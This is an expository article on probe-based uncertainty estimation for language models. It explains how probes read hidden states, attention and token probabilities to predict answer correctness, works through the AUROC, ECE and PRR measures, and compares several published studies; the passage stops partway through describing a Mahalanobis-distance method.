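# Probe-based uncertainty estimation for language models: which layer, which feature, which tokens, and why published results are hard to compare

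## What an uncertainty probe is and the three choices in building one

An uncertainty probe is a small statistical model that predicts whether a language model's answer is correct. Its input is a set of internal numbers that the language model computes while producing the answer. Language models produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same fluent prose as true ones. A score that flagged likely errors would let a system withhold an answer, look something up or pass the question to a person.

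Probes are appealing largely because they need little extra computation. Some other methods make the model answer the same question several times and compare the results, whereas a probe uses numbers the model has already computed in producing a single answer. In recent years researchers have published many probes that take their input from different places inside the model, and the reported results conflict. Two studies vary the design one choice at a time. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to find out which designs keep working on unfamiliar data. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of probe input under matched conditions.

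### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "The capital is Canberra." If no word is split, the answer has five tokens, including the full stop. Suppose also that the model has 32 layers, which is common for a model with about eight billion parameters.

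Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer's computation in three phases. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (here, 4,096). The vector then passes through 32 layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. The result after layer 16, for example, is the starting vector plus the updates from the first 16 layers. In the last phase, the model uses the final vector to predict the next token.

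A hidden state, written h(layer, token), is the model's vector for one token after one layer. In the example, h(16, 4) is the hidden state for *Canberra*, the fourth token of the answer, after layer 16. The token's starting vector is h(0, token).

Each layer's update has two parts. The first, attention, carries information from one token to another. A layer contains many attention heads, and each head assigns a positive weight to the current token and every earlier token, including those in the question. These attention weights add up to one, and the head combines information from the tokens in proportion to them. For instance, while the model processes *is*, one head might place most of its weight on *Australia*. The second part, the feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately.

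After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector for the latest token by a large matrix to get one number for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. After *is*, the probabilities might be 0.70 for *Canberra* and 0.20 for *Sydney*, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, always appends the most probable token to the text and then repeats the computation for the next one.

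The model therefore uses h(32, 3), the final hidden state for *is*, to select *Canberra*. It computes h(32, 4) in the next pass, when *Canberra* is already part of the input, and uses that state to select the full stop.

The hidden states of an answer form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token:

| | *The* | *capital* | *is* | *Canberra* | *.* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 32 | h(32, 1) | h(32, 2) | h(32, 3) | h(32, 4) | h(32, 5) |
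| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Layer 16 | h(16, 1) | h(16, 2) | h(16, 3) | h(16, 4) | h(16, 5) |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Layer 0 | h(0, 1) | h(0, 2) | h(0, 3) | h(0, 4) | h(0, 5) |

Counting layer 0, the grid has 33 rows and five columns, so a four-word sentence produces 165 vectors, or about 676,000 numbers. The question's tokens have their own columns to the left. Each layer has its own attention weights, which link a column to the columns before it. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the top row.

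### Training a probe

Training begins with questions that have known answers. Srey and colleagues used seven datasets, with 1,000 questions from most of them, and had each language model answer every question by greedy decoding. They prompted the models to be concise and output only the final answer.

Each answer then needs a correctness label, such as 1 for "The capital is Canberra" and 0 for "The capital is Sydney". For multiple-choice and yes/no questions, a program can compare the answer with the reference. Free-form answers are harder to judge, so their labels come from a text-similarity score, another language model or a person, and this choice affects the results.

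Next, while the model generates an answer, the software saves the parts of the computation that the probe will use. It might save the five hidden states in row 16 and average them into one vector of 4,096 numbers. Srey and colleagues then standardise each number in that vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that numbers on a large scale do not dominate the others. They compute both statistics from the training answers alone to keep information about the test answers out of the probe.

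Now the probe itself can be fitted. Srey and colleagues train on 80 per cent of the answers and keep 20 per cent for testing. Their default is a linear probe, which estimates

P(correct) = σ(w · f + b)

Here f is the standardised vector, w holds one weight for each number in it, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce a penalty. The penalty is −ln(P) for a correct answer and −ln(1 − P) for an incorrect one. A probe output of 0.9 therefore gives a penalty of 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is incorrect. Training the probe does not change the language model.

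To score a new answer, the software extracts the same signals, standardises them with the saved statistics and applies the formula. This requires no label.

Stacey and colleagues follow the same outline with a larger probe. They mostly use SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023. It passes the vector through three intermediate stages of 256, 128 and 64 numbers before producing a score. They train on 1,800 examples, usually labelled with graded values between 0 and 1. On a vector of 4,096 numbers, such a probe has about 1.1 million adjustable weights. Even a linear probe on the same vector has 4,097, more than two per training example. Many different settings of the weights can therefore fit the training answers about equally well but give different scores on new ones.

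### Layer, feature and tokens

A probe of this kind needs an input of fixed length, but the grid grows with every token of the answer. The probe's builder has to make three choices to reduce the grid to a fixed length.

- **Which layer?** The probe can take one row, such as the middle or the last, or several rows together.
- **Which feature?** The hidden states are the most direct option. The probe can instead take the attention weights that helped to produce them, the token probabilities that follow from them, or a structured feature, which is a compact quantity that a fixed formula or a fitted density derives from the raw signals.
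- **Which tokens?** The probe can take a single column, such as the last, or combine several columns by averaging. The name for this step is token pooling.

The table shows what some of the two studies' inputs would be for the Canberra answer, assuming each layer has 32 attention heads.

| Input to the probe | Layers | Tokens | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state | 32 | the full stop only | 4,096 |
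| Middle-layer average | 16 | mean of all five | 4,096 |
| Hidden states from every layer | 0 to 32, side by side | mean of all five | 135,168 |
| Attention to the preceding token | 1 to 32, every head | mean of all five | 1,024 |
| Ten highest next-token probabilities | output of layer 32 | mean of all five | 10 |

The final hidden state in the first row belongs to a full stop, but it can still indicate whether the claim about Canberra is true. Attention heads can carry information to that position from every earlier token, though only an experiment can show whether they have carried enough.

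The first two inputs in the table have the same size but differ in both layer and tokens. If one does better, we can't tell from that result which difference was responsible. Published probes often differ in their feature, shape and labels too. The choices also constrain each other. If an input keeps every layer, there is no single layer to choose, and token probabilities normally exist only at the output.

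### Correctness and calibration

The word "uncertainty" has several meanings in this literature. Liang and colleagues use it only for the spread in a model's predictive state, for example how widely its probability is distributed over possible next tokens. That quantity has no reference answer, so researchers evaluate uncertainty scores against something they can check, which for the probes discussed here is whether the answer is correct. A probe that outputs 0.8 expresses 80 per cent confidence that the answer is right, and its uncertainty is the remaining 0.2.

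A set of scores is well calibrated if confidence matches accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the answers with a confidence near 0.8 are correct. A well-calibrated probe can still fail to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, if a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and a probe gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, the probe is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding which answers to reject. A probe can also score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still be poorly calibrated because all of its scores are far too low.

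### Measuring a probe

Five answers are enough to show how the common measures work. Uncertainty in this table is one minus confidence.

| Answer | Correctness | Confidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| D | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| E | 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the two incorrect ones gives six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except one, where D is correct but scores below C. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

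Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the confidence scores with how often the answers are right. In the version Srey and colleagues use, the scores fall into ten bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). Each bin's gap is the difference between its average confidence and its share of correct answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and 0 is a perfect result. In the example, every answer has a bin to itself, so the ECE is (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.65 + 0.45 + 0.15) ÷ 5 = 0.29. A real evaluation needs far more answers for the ECE to be reliable.

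If the probe halved all five confidence scores, the ECE would rise to about 0.45, but the AUROC would stay at 0.83 because the order of the answers would be the same. As Liang and colleagues point out, ranking measures depend only on the order of the scores, while calibration measures depend on their values.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), the main measure that Stacey and colleagues report, is also a ranking measure. It simulates a system that discards its most uncertain answers first. The average correctness of the remaining answers, plotted after each rejection, forms a curve. PRR compares the area under this curve (AUC) with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that always discards the worst remaining answer.

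PRR = (AUC of the estimate − AUC of random) ÷ (AUC of the oracle − AUC of random)

Rejecting the five answers above by uncertainty score removes E first, then D, C and B. The oracle would remove the incorrect answers, C and E, first. Random rejection leaves the expected average at 0.60 throughout.

| Answers rejected | Estimate | Oracle | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
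| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Area (mean of the five values) | 0.803 | 0.870 | 0.600 |

The PRR is therefore (0.803 − 0.600) ÷ (0.870 − 0.600) = 0.75. The curve dips after the second rejection because D, which was correct, is discarded before C. A PRR of 1 would match the oracle, and 0 would match chance. If the uncertainty ranking were reversed, the PRR would be −0.79, because the system would discard its good answers first.

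PRR also works with graded correctness scores, such as 0.7 for a partly correct answer, whereas AUROC requires a yes/no label. The same five answers scored 0.83 on one measure and 0.75 on the other, so a PRR from one study cannot be compared directly with an AUROC from another.

A trained probe also needs a baseline for comparison, usually maximum sequence probability (MSP), which is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Some papers use the abbreviation for other quantities. MSP requires no training and is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the text before it. If the five tokens of the Canberra answer had probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.99, 0.70 and 0.98, the MSP would be 0.58.

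Most of the loss comes from *Canberra*, as it should, but some comes from *The*, because the model could have opened the sentence differently even with no doubt about the capital. Longer answers also tend to have lower MSP, because each additional token multiplies it by a number below one. An answer of fifty tokens with a probability of 0.98 each has an MSP of only 0.36. Stacey and colleagues tested MSP on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and measured an average PRR of 0.57 over three datasets with short answers and −0.01 over three with long ones.

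### Distribution shift

All of these measures depend on the answers used to train the probe. A probe learns whatever patterns separate correct from incorrect answers in its training set, and some of those patterns may not hold in other data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in training and the data encountered in use.

Stacey and colleagues hold the amount of training data at 1,800 examples and change where the examples come from. Their settings for TriviaQA, a dataset of general-knowledge questions, illustrate the main cases:

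- **In-distribution:** all 1,800 training examples come from TriviaQA itself, and the probe is tested on other TriviaQA questions.
- **Near shift:** TriviaQA is left out. The probe trains on 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, six of them with questions and answers and three with summaries of texts.
- **Far shift:** the probe trains only on summaries, 600 from each of three datasets, and then has to judge answers to trivia questions.

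They also train on a single dataset. For TriviaQA, they might train the probe only on medical questions from the MedQUAD dataset, which keeps the task the same but removes the variety of the near-shift mix.

"Near" and "far" describe how the researchers assembled the training data, not a measured distance. Answer length, subject matter and difficulty all change between the settings. For example, answers in TriviaQA average 2.3 words, while the summaries in two of the far-shift training sets average 21 and 54 words. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix these factors, and they average over several test datasets to limit the influence of any one. MSP is a fixed point of comparison because it has no training data, so its PRR of 0.57 on the short-answer datasets is the same in every setting.

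## The case for reading a hidden state directly

The simplest uncertainty probe applies a small classifier to a single hidden state, often the one for the last token of the answer. People who favour this design think the state already contains most of the information a probe can use, so more elaborate inputs would add little. The probe also needs very little computation, since a linear one adds only 4,097 weights to the model's eight billion or so.

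### Why a hidden state might reflect truth

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true to predict what follows it. For example, text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to call the claim an old misconception, while text that follows "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to turn to the other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well must represent the two sentences differently, and a classifier may be able to detect the difference.

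A model can produce a false sentence even when its hidden state at the end of the sentence reflects that it is false. One reason is that the model writes one token at a time and can't go back. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible opening because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. When Azaria and Mitchell gave this opening to GPT-4, it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which made the sentence false. The error did not yet exist when the model chose "smallest", but the hidden state at the end of the sentence can reflect it. Another reason is that the probability of a true fact may be split among many phrasings, so that one false phrasing is more likely than any single true one.

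### SAPLMA, the starting point

Azaria and Mitchell tested the idea with a method they called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). Many later papers use it as a baseline, though not always in its original form. For example, *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes it as averaging over all tokens.

In the original experiment, Azaria and Mitchell used true and false statements rather than questions and answers. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, they started from a table of facts. The row for hydrogen gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and taking the number from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth, they asked ChatGPT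 for well-known scientific facts and their opposites, had two people check them, and dropped 48 that either person questioned.

Azaria and Mitchell then fed each statement to two open models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, and saved the hidden state for the statement's final word. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. They expected the last layer to focus on the next token and the early layers to process low-level features of the input, but they did not know which layer in between would work best, so they trained separate classifiers on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32.

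Each classifier was the small three-stage network described earlier, trained for five passes over the data with untuned settings. The researchers always tested it on a topic absent from its training data. To test it on statements about cities, for example, they trained it on the 4,626 statements about the other topics. They repeated each run three times with different starting weights and averaged the results.

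The first two columns of results below show the average accuracy over the six held-out topics. Half of the statements are false, so guessing would score about 0.50. The last column is for a separate test on sentences that OPT-6.7b generated.

| Layer | OPT-6.7b, held-out topics | LLaMA2-7b, held-out topics | OPT-6.7b, its own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
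| 24 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 28 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

These were good results for the time. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with three or five labelled examples in the prompt, gave an accuracy of 0.54. The same classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and much smaller language model, also reached 0.54, so the statements' wording alone revealed little about whether they were true. Accuracy varied by topic. On layer 16 of LLaMA2-7b, it was 0.92 for cities but only 0.69 for chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training data contained much more text about cities, though they did not test this.

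They also checked whether the classifier was memorising its training statements. Its training accuracy on layer 20 of OPT-6.7b was 86.4 per cent with the real labels and 62.5 per cent with randomly shuffled labels. The gap suggests that the real labels follow a pattern in the hidden states. It does not rule out memorisation altogether, since five training passes may be too few for a network of this size to memorise everything it could.

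The test on OPT's own sentences is closer to what an uncertainty probe has to do. Azaria and Mitchell gave the model a true statement, let it write the next one, and kept 245 factual sentences, which three people labelled. They trained the classifiers on all six topics of the original dataset. Accuracy was lower than on the held-out topics at all five layers. The best layer for this model also moved from 20 to 28, and they had no explanation for the change. Part of the problem was the cut-off, which led the classifier to classify about 70 per cent of the sentences as true when fewer than half were. Its ranking was better than its accuracy implies, with an AUROC of 0.76 at layer 28. When they used 30 per cent of the sentences to choose a new cut-off, accuracy on the rest rose to 0.71.

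The classifier's output is not just a rescaled sentence probability. Azaria and Mitchell compared it with the probability OPT-6.7b gives to a small set of example sentences. "The Earth is flat" was the most probable sentence in the set, presumably because it is a common phrase, but the classifier gave it a truth score of only 0.03. The false sentence "Humans don't need water" was about 400,000 times as probable as a longer true one about water being essential, but the classifier scored the true one higher. It misjudged "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", scoring it at 0.05, although the researchers count it as true because "basketeer" is a rare word for a basketball player. A few chosen examples can't settle whether the classifier only detects how familiar a sentence is.

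### Predicting the spread of meanings

SAPLMA needs labels that come from outside the model. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) instead trained a probe to predict how much the model's own answers would vary in meaning if it answered the same question repeatedly.

The measure of this variation is semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues sample ten answers and use a second language model to group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

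semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose that six of ten answers name Canberra as the capital of Australia, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The semantic entropy is 0.90. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. Ten that all name the same city would give 0, even if that city were Sydney, so the measure misses errors the model makes consistently.

Computing semantic entropy typically takes five to ten times as much compute as producing one answer, because it requires sampling several answers. A trained probe needs only one answer and its hidden state. To train it, the researchers generate an answer to each question by greedy decoding, save a hidden state from it, then sample ten more answers and compute their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible,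 and fit a linear probe to predict the group. Training doesn't require anyone to mark answers as right or wrong.

Kossen and colleagues trained probes at every layer on the hidden state at two token positions, the last token of the input and the last token of the answer. On short answers, the probes at the end of the answer distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, generally rising towards the later layers. The probes at the end of the input did only slightly worse, so a system could estimate whether a question is likely to produce inconsistent answers before it generates any text.

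In another test, Llama-2-7B answered trivia questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, its accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's training data included no questions with passages, but its estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, fell too. This is better evidence that the probe tracks the model's uncertainty than a high AUROC alone, because the estimate fell with that uncertainty even though the questions stayed the same.

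The researchers compared how well semantic entropy probes and probes trained on correctness detect wrong answers. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two were about equal. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC was at most 0.03 in either direction. On datasets the probes had not trained on, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC in all six combinations, by 0.02 to 0.11. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe. For each model, the researchers joined the hidden states from five adjacent layers that had performed well, rather than using a single state, and they often chose different layers for the two kinds of probe. For Llama-2-7B, they used layers 28 to 32 for entropy and 18 to 22 for correctness.

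Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from a hidden state than correctness is, because entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on outside facts and noisy labels. Their probes predicted entropy with a higher AUROC than they predicted correctness, which supports this view. The results strengthen the case for reading hidden states but are a reason to doubt training probes on correctness labels, at least when the questions will differ from those used in training.

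### Do hidden states add anything to token probabilities?

A simple probe could also use token probabilities, which are available without access to the model's internal layers. Reading hidden states is worthwhile only if they contain information that token probabilities lack.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, give a theoretical reason to expect hidden states to contain information about correctness that the output probabilities lack. Consider an ordinary classifier that predicts a yes/no label Y from an input X and is trained to minimise cross-entropy, the penalty described earlier for fitting a probe. Ideally, it learns f(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), the true probability of a "yes". Once this probability is known, X provides no further information about Y, which is why methods for recalibrating ordinary classifiers usually use only the output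 score. A language model is trained to predict the next token, not whether its answer is correct, so the same guarantee does not apply to its output probabilities. Liu and colleagues note that under a different training objective, the input can contain information about the label that the output leaves out. This shows only that hidden states may contain more information than the probabilities, and experiments are needed to establish whether they do.

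The experiment compares two probes. For free-form tasks, the "grey-box" probe uses 20 features that summarize the model's next-token probabilities over the question and the answer, such as the average and maximum entropy and the average log probability. The "white-box" probe adds to these the middle-layer hidden states for the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, that makes 8,212 inputs in total.

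With limited training data, so many inputs can hide the useful ones. Liu and colleagues therefore select 300 individual numbers from the hidden states in three batches of 100:

- the numbers with the largest weights in a Lasso regression, a linear model whose penalty pushes most weights to zero;
- those with the highest mutual information with the correctness label, which can pick up relationships that are not straight lines;
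- those with the strongest correlation with the label, positive or negative.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then makes the final estimate. The table lists the AUROC of the grey-box version, then of the white-box version. CoQA consists of questions about a given passage, WMT-14 is a translation task, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. For MMLU, the grey-box version has five features and the white-box version uses only the answer's hidden state.

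| Dataset | Gemma-7B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.866 → 0.882 | 0.811 → 0.897 | 0.861 → 0.874 |
| CoQA | 0.737 → 0.762 | 0.667 → 0.807 | 0.737 → 0.769 |
| WMT-14 | 0.829 → 0.855 | 0.724 → 0.779 | 0.724 → 0.745 |
| MMLU | 0.776 → 0.833 | 0.698 → 0.719 | 0.793 → 0.830 |

The white-box version is better in all twelve cases, usually by a few hundredths and once by 0.14, so hidden states do seem to help. But the white-box version also uses the probabilities, and it is a random forest, so the comparison doesn't show how well a hidden state would do alone or with a linear probe.

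Liu and colleagues passed LLaMA2-7B's trivia answers through Gemma-7B and trained a probe on Gemma-7B's signals. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.897 using LLaMA2-7B's own signals. They suggest that Gemma-7B may encode better knowledge about whether those answers are right. If so, some of what a probe detects is knowledge about the subject, which any capable model might have, rather than the first model's uncertainty. That doesn't make the probe less useful, but it makes its success weaker evidence that models represent their own uncertainty.

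### How many labels a probe needs

Most of the effort in training a probe on correctness goes into labelling, so it matters how many examples a probe needs before its performance levels off. Srey and colleagues varied the number of labelled examples for several strong features of Qwen-3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Average AUROC reached a useful level at about 128 to 256 examples and rose only modestly after that. The hidden state of the last token was among the features that worked well with few labels. One person could check 256 short answers by hand, far fewer than the thousands of statements Azaria and Mitchell used.

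A linear probe with so many more weights than examples can almost always fit its training answers perfectly, even if their labels are random. The finding is meaningful only because Srey and colleagues tested the probe on held-out answers. If 256 examples are enough to find a direction that also works on those answers, the signal must be fairly prominent in the hidden state.

Srey and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with two neural networks that were more flexible. These helped with weak inputs, such as a single summary number, but helped little with hidden states. They conclude that factuality information is "largely linearly accessible", meaning that a weighted sum can extract most of what their probes could find. Both tests used only Qwen-3-8B, so the figure of 128 to 256 is a rough guide and may not hold for other models.

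Some labels may also be reusable in another language. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on a model's answers to French questions and applied it, without further training, to answers in other languages. On MKQA, which has the same questions in many languages, the probe reading Qwen3-8B's last answer token had an AUROC of 0.82 in both French and Spanish, but only 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English. A probe trained on English answers scored 0.08 higher on English than the French probe did. The French probe's expected calibration error also rose from 0.12 in French to 0.22 in English.

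This supports the claim that a linear probe can read correctness, but it doesn't show that one layer is enough, because Kyriakou and colleagues apply the probe to a weighted average of the hidden states from every layer. They learn the weights along with the probe, and the middle layers mattered most. Changing the language is also a fairly narrow test, since the type of question and the expected answers stay the same.

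### What held-out examples can't show

Most of the results above come from test examples that resemble the training examples. Keeping some answers out of training prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising them, but the probe can still rely on the topics, question formats and labelling method that the two sets share.

A probe can score well by detecting only the subject of a question. If a model answers 90 per cent of geography questions correctly but only 40 per cent of history questions, such a probe would score an AUROC of 0.77 on held-out questions split evenly between the two subjects. It would be of no use on geography questions alone. Kossen and colleagues suspect something similar in one of their own results. Their probes for Llama-2-7B did surprisingly well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even in early layers. Many of these questions need only a yes or no, which leaves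 little room for answers to differ in meaning, so a probe could predict low entropy just by detecting the type of question.

Azaria and Mitchell guarded against this by holding out whole topics, but most of their statements followed the same few patterns. Accuracy at OPT's best layer fell from 0.71 to 0.60 on sentences the model had written itself. Liu and colleagues also found that hidden states helped less on new data. On CoQA answers from LLaMA3-8B, the white-box probe led the grey-box probe by 0.032 when both were trained on CoQA, but by only 0.011 when both were trained on TriviaQA. Srey and colleagues' probes also performed clearly worse on other datasets, especially when the task changed too.

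## The case for features built from attention, probabilities and several layers

Hidden-state probes do worse on unfamiliar questions, possibly because a hidden state contains too much information. The state at the end of "The capital is Canberra" has to support whatever the model writes next, so it also encodes that the text is about Australia, is in English and answers a question. A probe with 4,096 weights can learn to rely on any of these. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) leaves hidden states out of its probe largely for this reason.

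The alternative is to compute a quantity that reflects the answer's reliability but not its subject. For example, an attention head might place 0.8 of its weight on the question in answers about both geography and medicine. A probe that receives only such numbers has less opportunity to learn the subject. If the numbers also change when the model makes a mistake, the probe should keep working on new subjects.

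Some designed features can also add information. Liang and colleagues rank the model's internal signals by how much information they carry. The layers' updates determine the hidden state, but many different sets of updates could produce the same state, so the state loses some of the information in them. A feature computed from one hidden state can't contain more information than that state, and can help only by making the useful part easier to learn. That one state doesn't determine the attention weights or the states at other layers, so they may contain information it lacks.

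### Attention to the prompt and to recent tokens

When a model summarises an article or answers a question about a passage, the right facts are in the prompt, but the model sometimes writes something the prompt doesn't support. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that such errors depend on how much attention the model gives to the prompt and how much to its own text. They measure this with the lookback ratio. For one attention head, with N tokens in the prompt and n tokens written so far:

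A(prompt) = total attention weight on the prompt ÷ N

A(new) = total attention weight on the new tokens ÷ n

lookback ratio = A(prompt) ÷ (A(prompt) + A(new))

Suppose the prompt has ten tokens and the model has written four. If the head places 0.8 of its weight on the prompt and 0.2 on the new tokens, the average weights per token are 0.08 and 0.05, and the ratio is 0.62. If it places 0.4 on the prompt and 0.6 on the new tokens, the ratio falls to 0.21. The ratio leaves out the subject of the text, but it still depends on length because the formula uses averages per token. With 40 new tokens, the 0.8 and 0.2 split would give a ratio of 0.94.

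A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 lookback ratios for each token. Chuang and colleagues average each ratio over a span of text and feed the averages to a linear probe. To train it, they had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions using supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts, and its marks agreed with human judgement 97 per cent of the time on a sample of 70 summaries.

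They scored two kinds of span. Marked spans are either entirely supported or entirely unsupported. Windows are eight-token chunks that count as unsupported if any part is unsupported. Windows are closer to real use, where nobody has marked the errors in advance. The table compares the lookback ratios with a hidden state from layer 28. Each cell gives the AUROC on the task used in training, then the AUROC on the other task.

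| Spans | Training task | Lookback ratios | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Questions | 0.912 → 0.853 | 0.914 → 0.836 |
| Marked | Summaries | 0.888 → 0.820 | 0.833 → 0.847 |
| Windows | Questions | 0.871 → 0.661 | 0.973 → 0.577 |
| Windows | Summaries | 0.853 → 0.660 | 0.952 → 0.588 |

The results on windows fit the argument for designed features well. The hidden state scores about 0.10 higher than the designed features on the training task, but 0.07 to 0.08 lower on the other task. The results on marked spans are less clear, because each input transfers better than the other in one direction. Even the better result on windows, 0.66, is not high.

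Chuang and colleagues also used the probes to guide the model's writing. The model sampled eight continuations, each eight tokens long, and kept the one with the highest probe score. All the probes were trained on news summaries from one dataset and tested on articles from another, XSum. Without guidance, 49.0 per cent of the summaries were correct. The lookback probe raised this to 58.6 per cent, while probes on three hidden layers gave between 47.5 and 48.9 per cent. All eight continuations belong to a summary of the same article, so a probe can't choose between them by recognising the article's subject.

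For some heads, more attention to the prompt indicates a supported answer, as Chuang and colleagues originally expected, but for others, more attention to the model's own text does. They suggest that the latter heads keep the answer consistent with itself. When they trained on questions and tested on marked spans in summaries, the 100 most influential heads, regardless of kind, gave an AUROC of 0.83, while 100 heads of only one kind gave about 0.75.

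Shelmanov and colleagues argue that the lookback ratio discards useful detail by averaging over so many tokens. Their probe, UHead, uses the individual attention weights from each token to the few tokens just before it. Two preceding tokens worked best in their tuning, which gives 2,048 weights per token for a model with 1,024 heads. When the model processes *Canberra*, for example, one head might place 0.30 of its weight on *is* and 0.05 on *capital*, and UHead receives both numbers. It also receives the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities.

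UHead judges one claim at a time. A small transformer reads these features for every token in the text, and a second network classifies the claim from the average of the transformer's outputs over the claim's tokens. UHead has about ten million weights, far more than a linear probe, but adds only 5 per cent to the time to generate an answer.

Shelmanov and colleagues trained UHead on 3,300 short biographies written by Mistral 7B. GPT-4o split the biographies into 57,671 claims and labelled each one. They tested UHead on biographies and on seven other subjects, such as cities, films and inventions. They measured performance by PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that the probe flags. Random scores give a PR-AUC equal to the proportion of unsupported claims,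 which differs between subjects.

| Input and probe | Biographies | Mean of seven other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Lookback ratios, linear probe | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Hidden states, SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| UHead | 0.66 | 0.44 |

UHead did best on both measures, but the rows differ in both probe and input. To isolate the effect of the input, Shelmanov and colleagues gave different inputs to the same type of transformer and tuned each version on biographies. Hidden states scored 0.58, lookback ratios 0.61, and UHead's attention weights and probabilities 0.64. Adding hidden states to UHead's features lowered the score from 0.64 to 0.59.

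The larger input contained everything in the smaller one, so the drop in performance must come from training. The versions with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes over the data, while those with attention features sometimes showed no overfitting after ten. This is good evidence that extra information can make a probe worse, but the probe had millions of weights, and a linear probe may be less sensitive. Srey and colleagues compared 19 inputs using linear probes and found that hidden states and attention features were both among the strongest on familiar data.

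### Distance from correct answers

If correct answers produce similar hidden states, an answer whose states lie far from them may be wrong. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the group varies in each direction:

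D = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is a token's hidden state, μ is the mean state of tokens from correct answers, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the state varies and which numbers vary together. For example, if a state had only two numbers, uncorrelated, with means of zero and variances of 4 and 0.25, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) would be the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their values of D would be 1 and 16. Only the second point is unusual, because tokens from correct answers often differ from the mean by 2 in the first number but almost never in the second.

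The full method, SATMD (supervised average token-level Mahalanobis distance), turns these distances into a probe:

1. Using half of the training answers, compute μ and Σ at each layer from the tokens of the correct answers.
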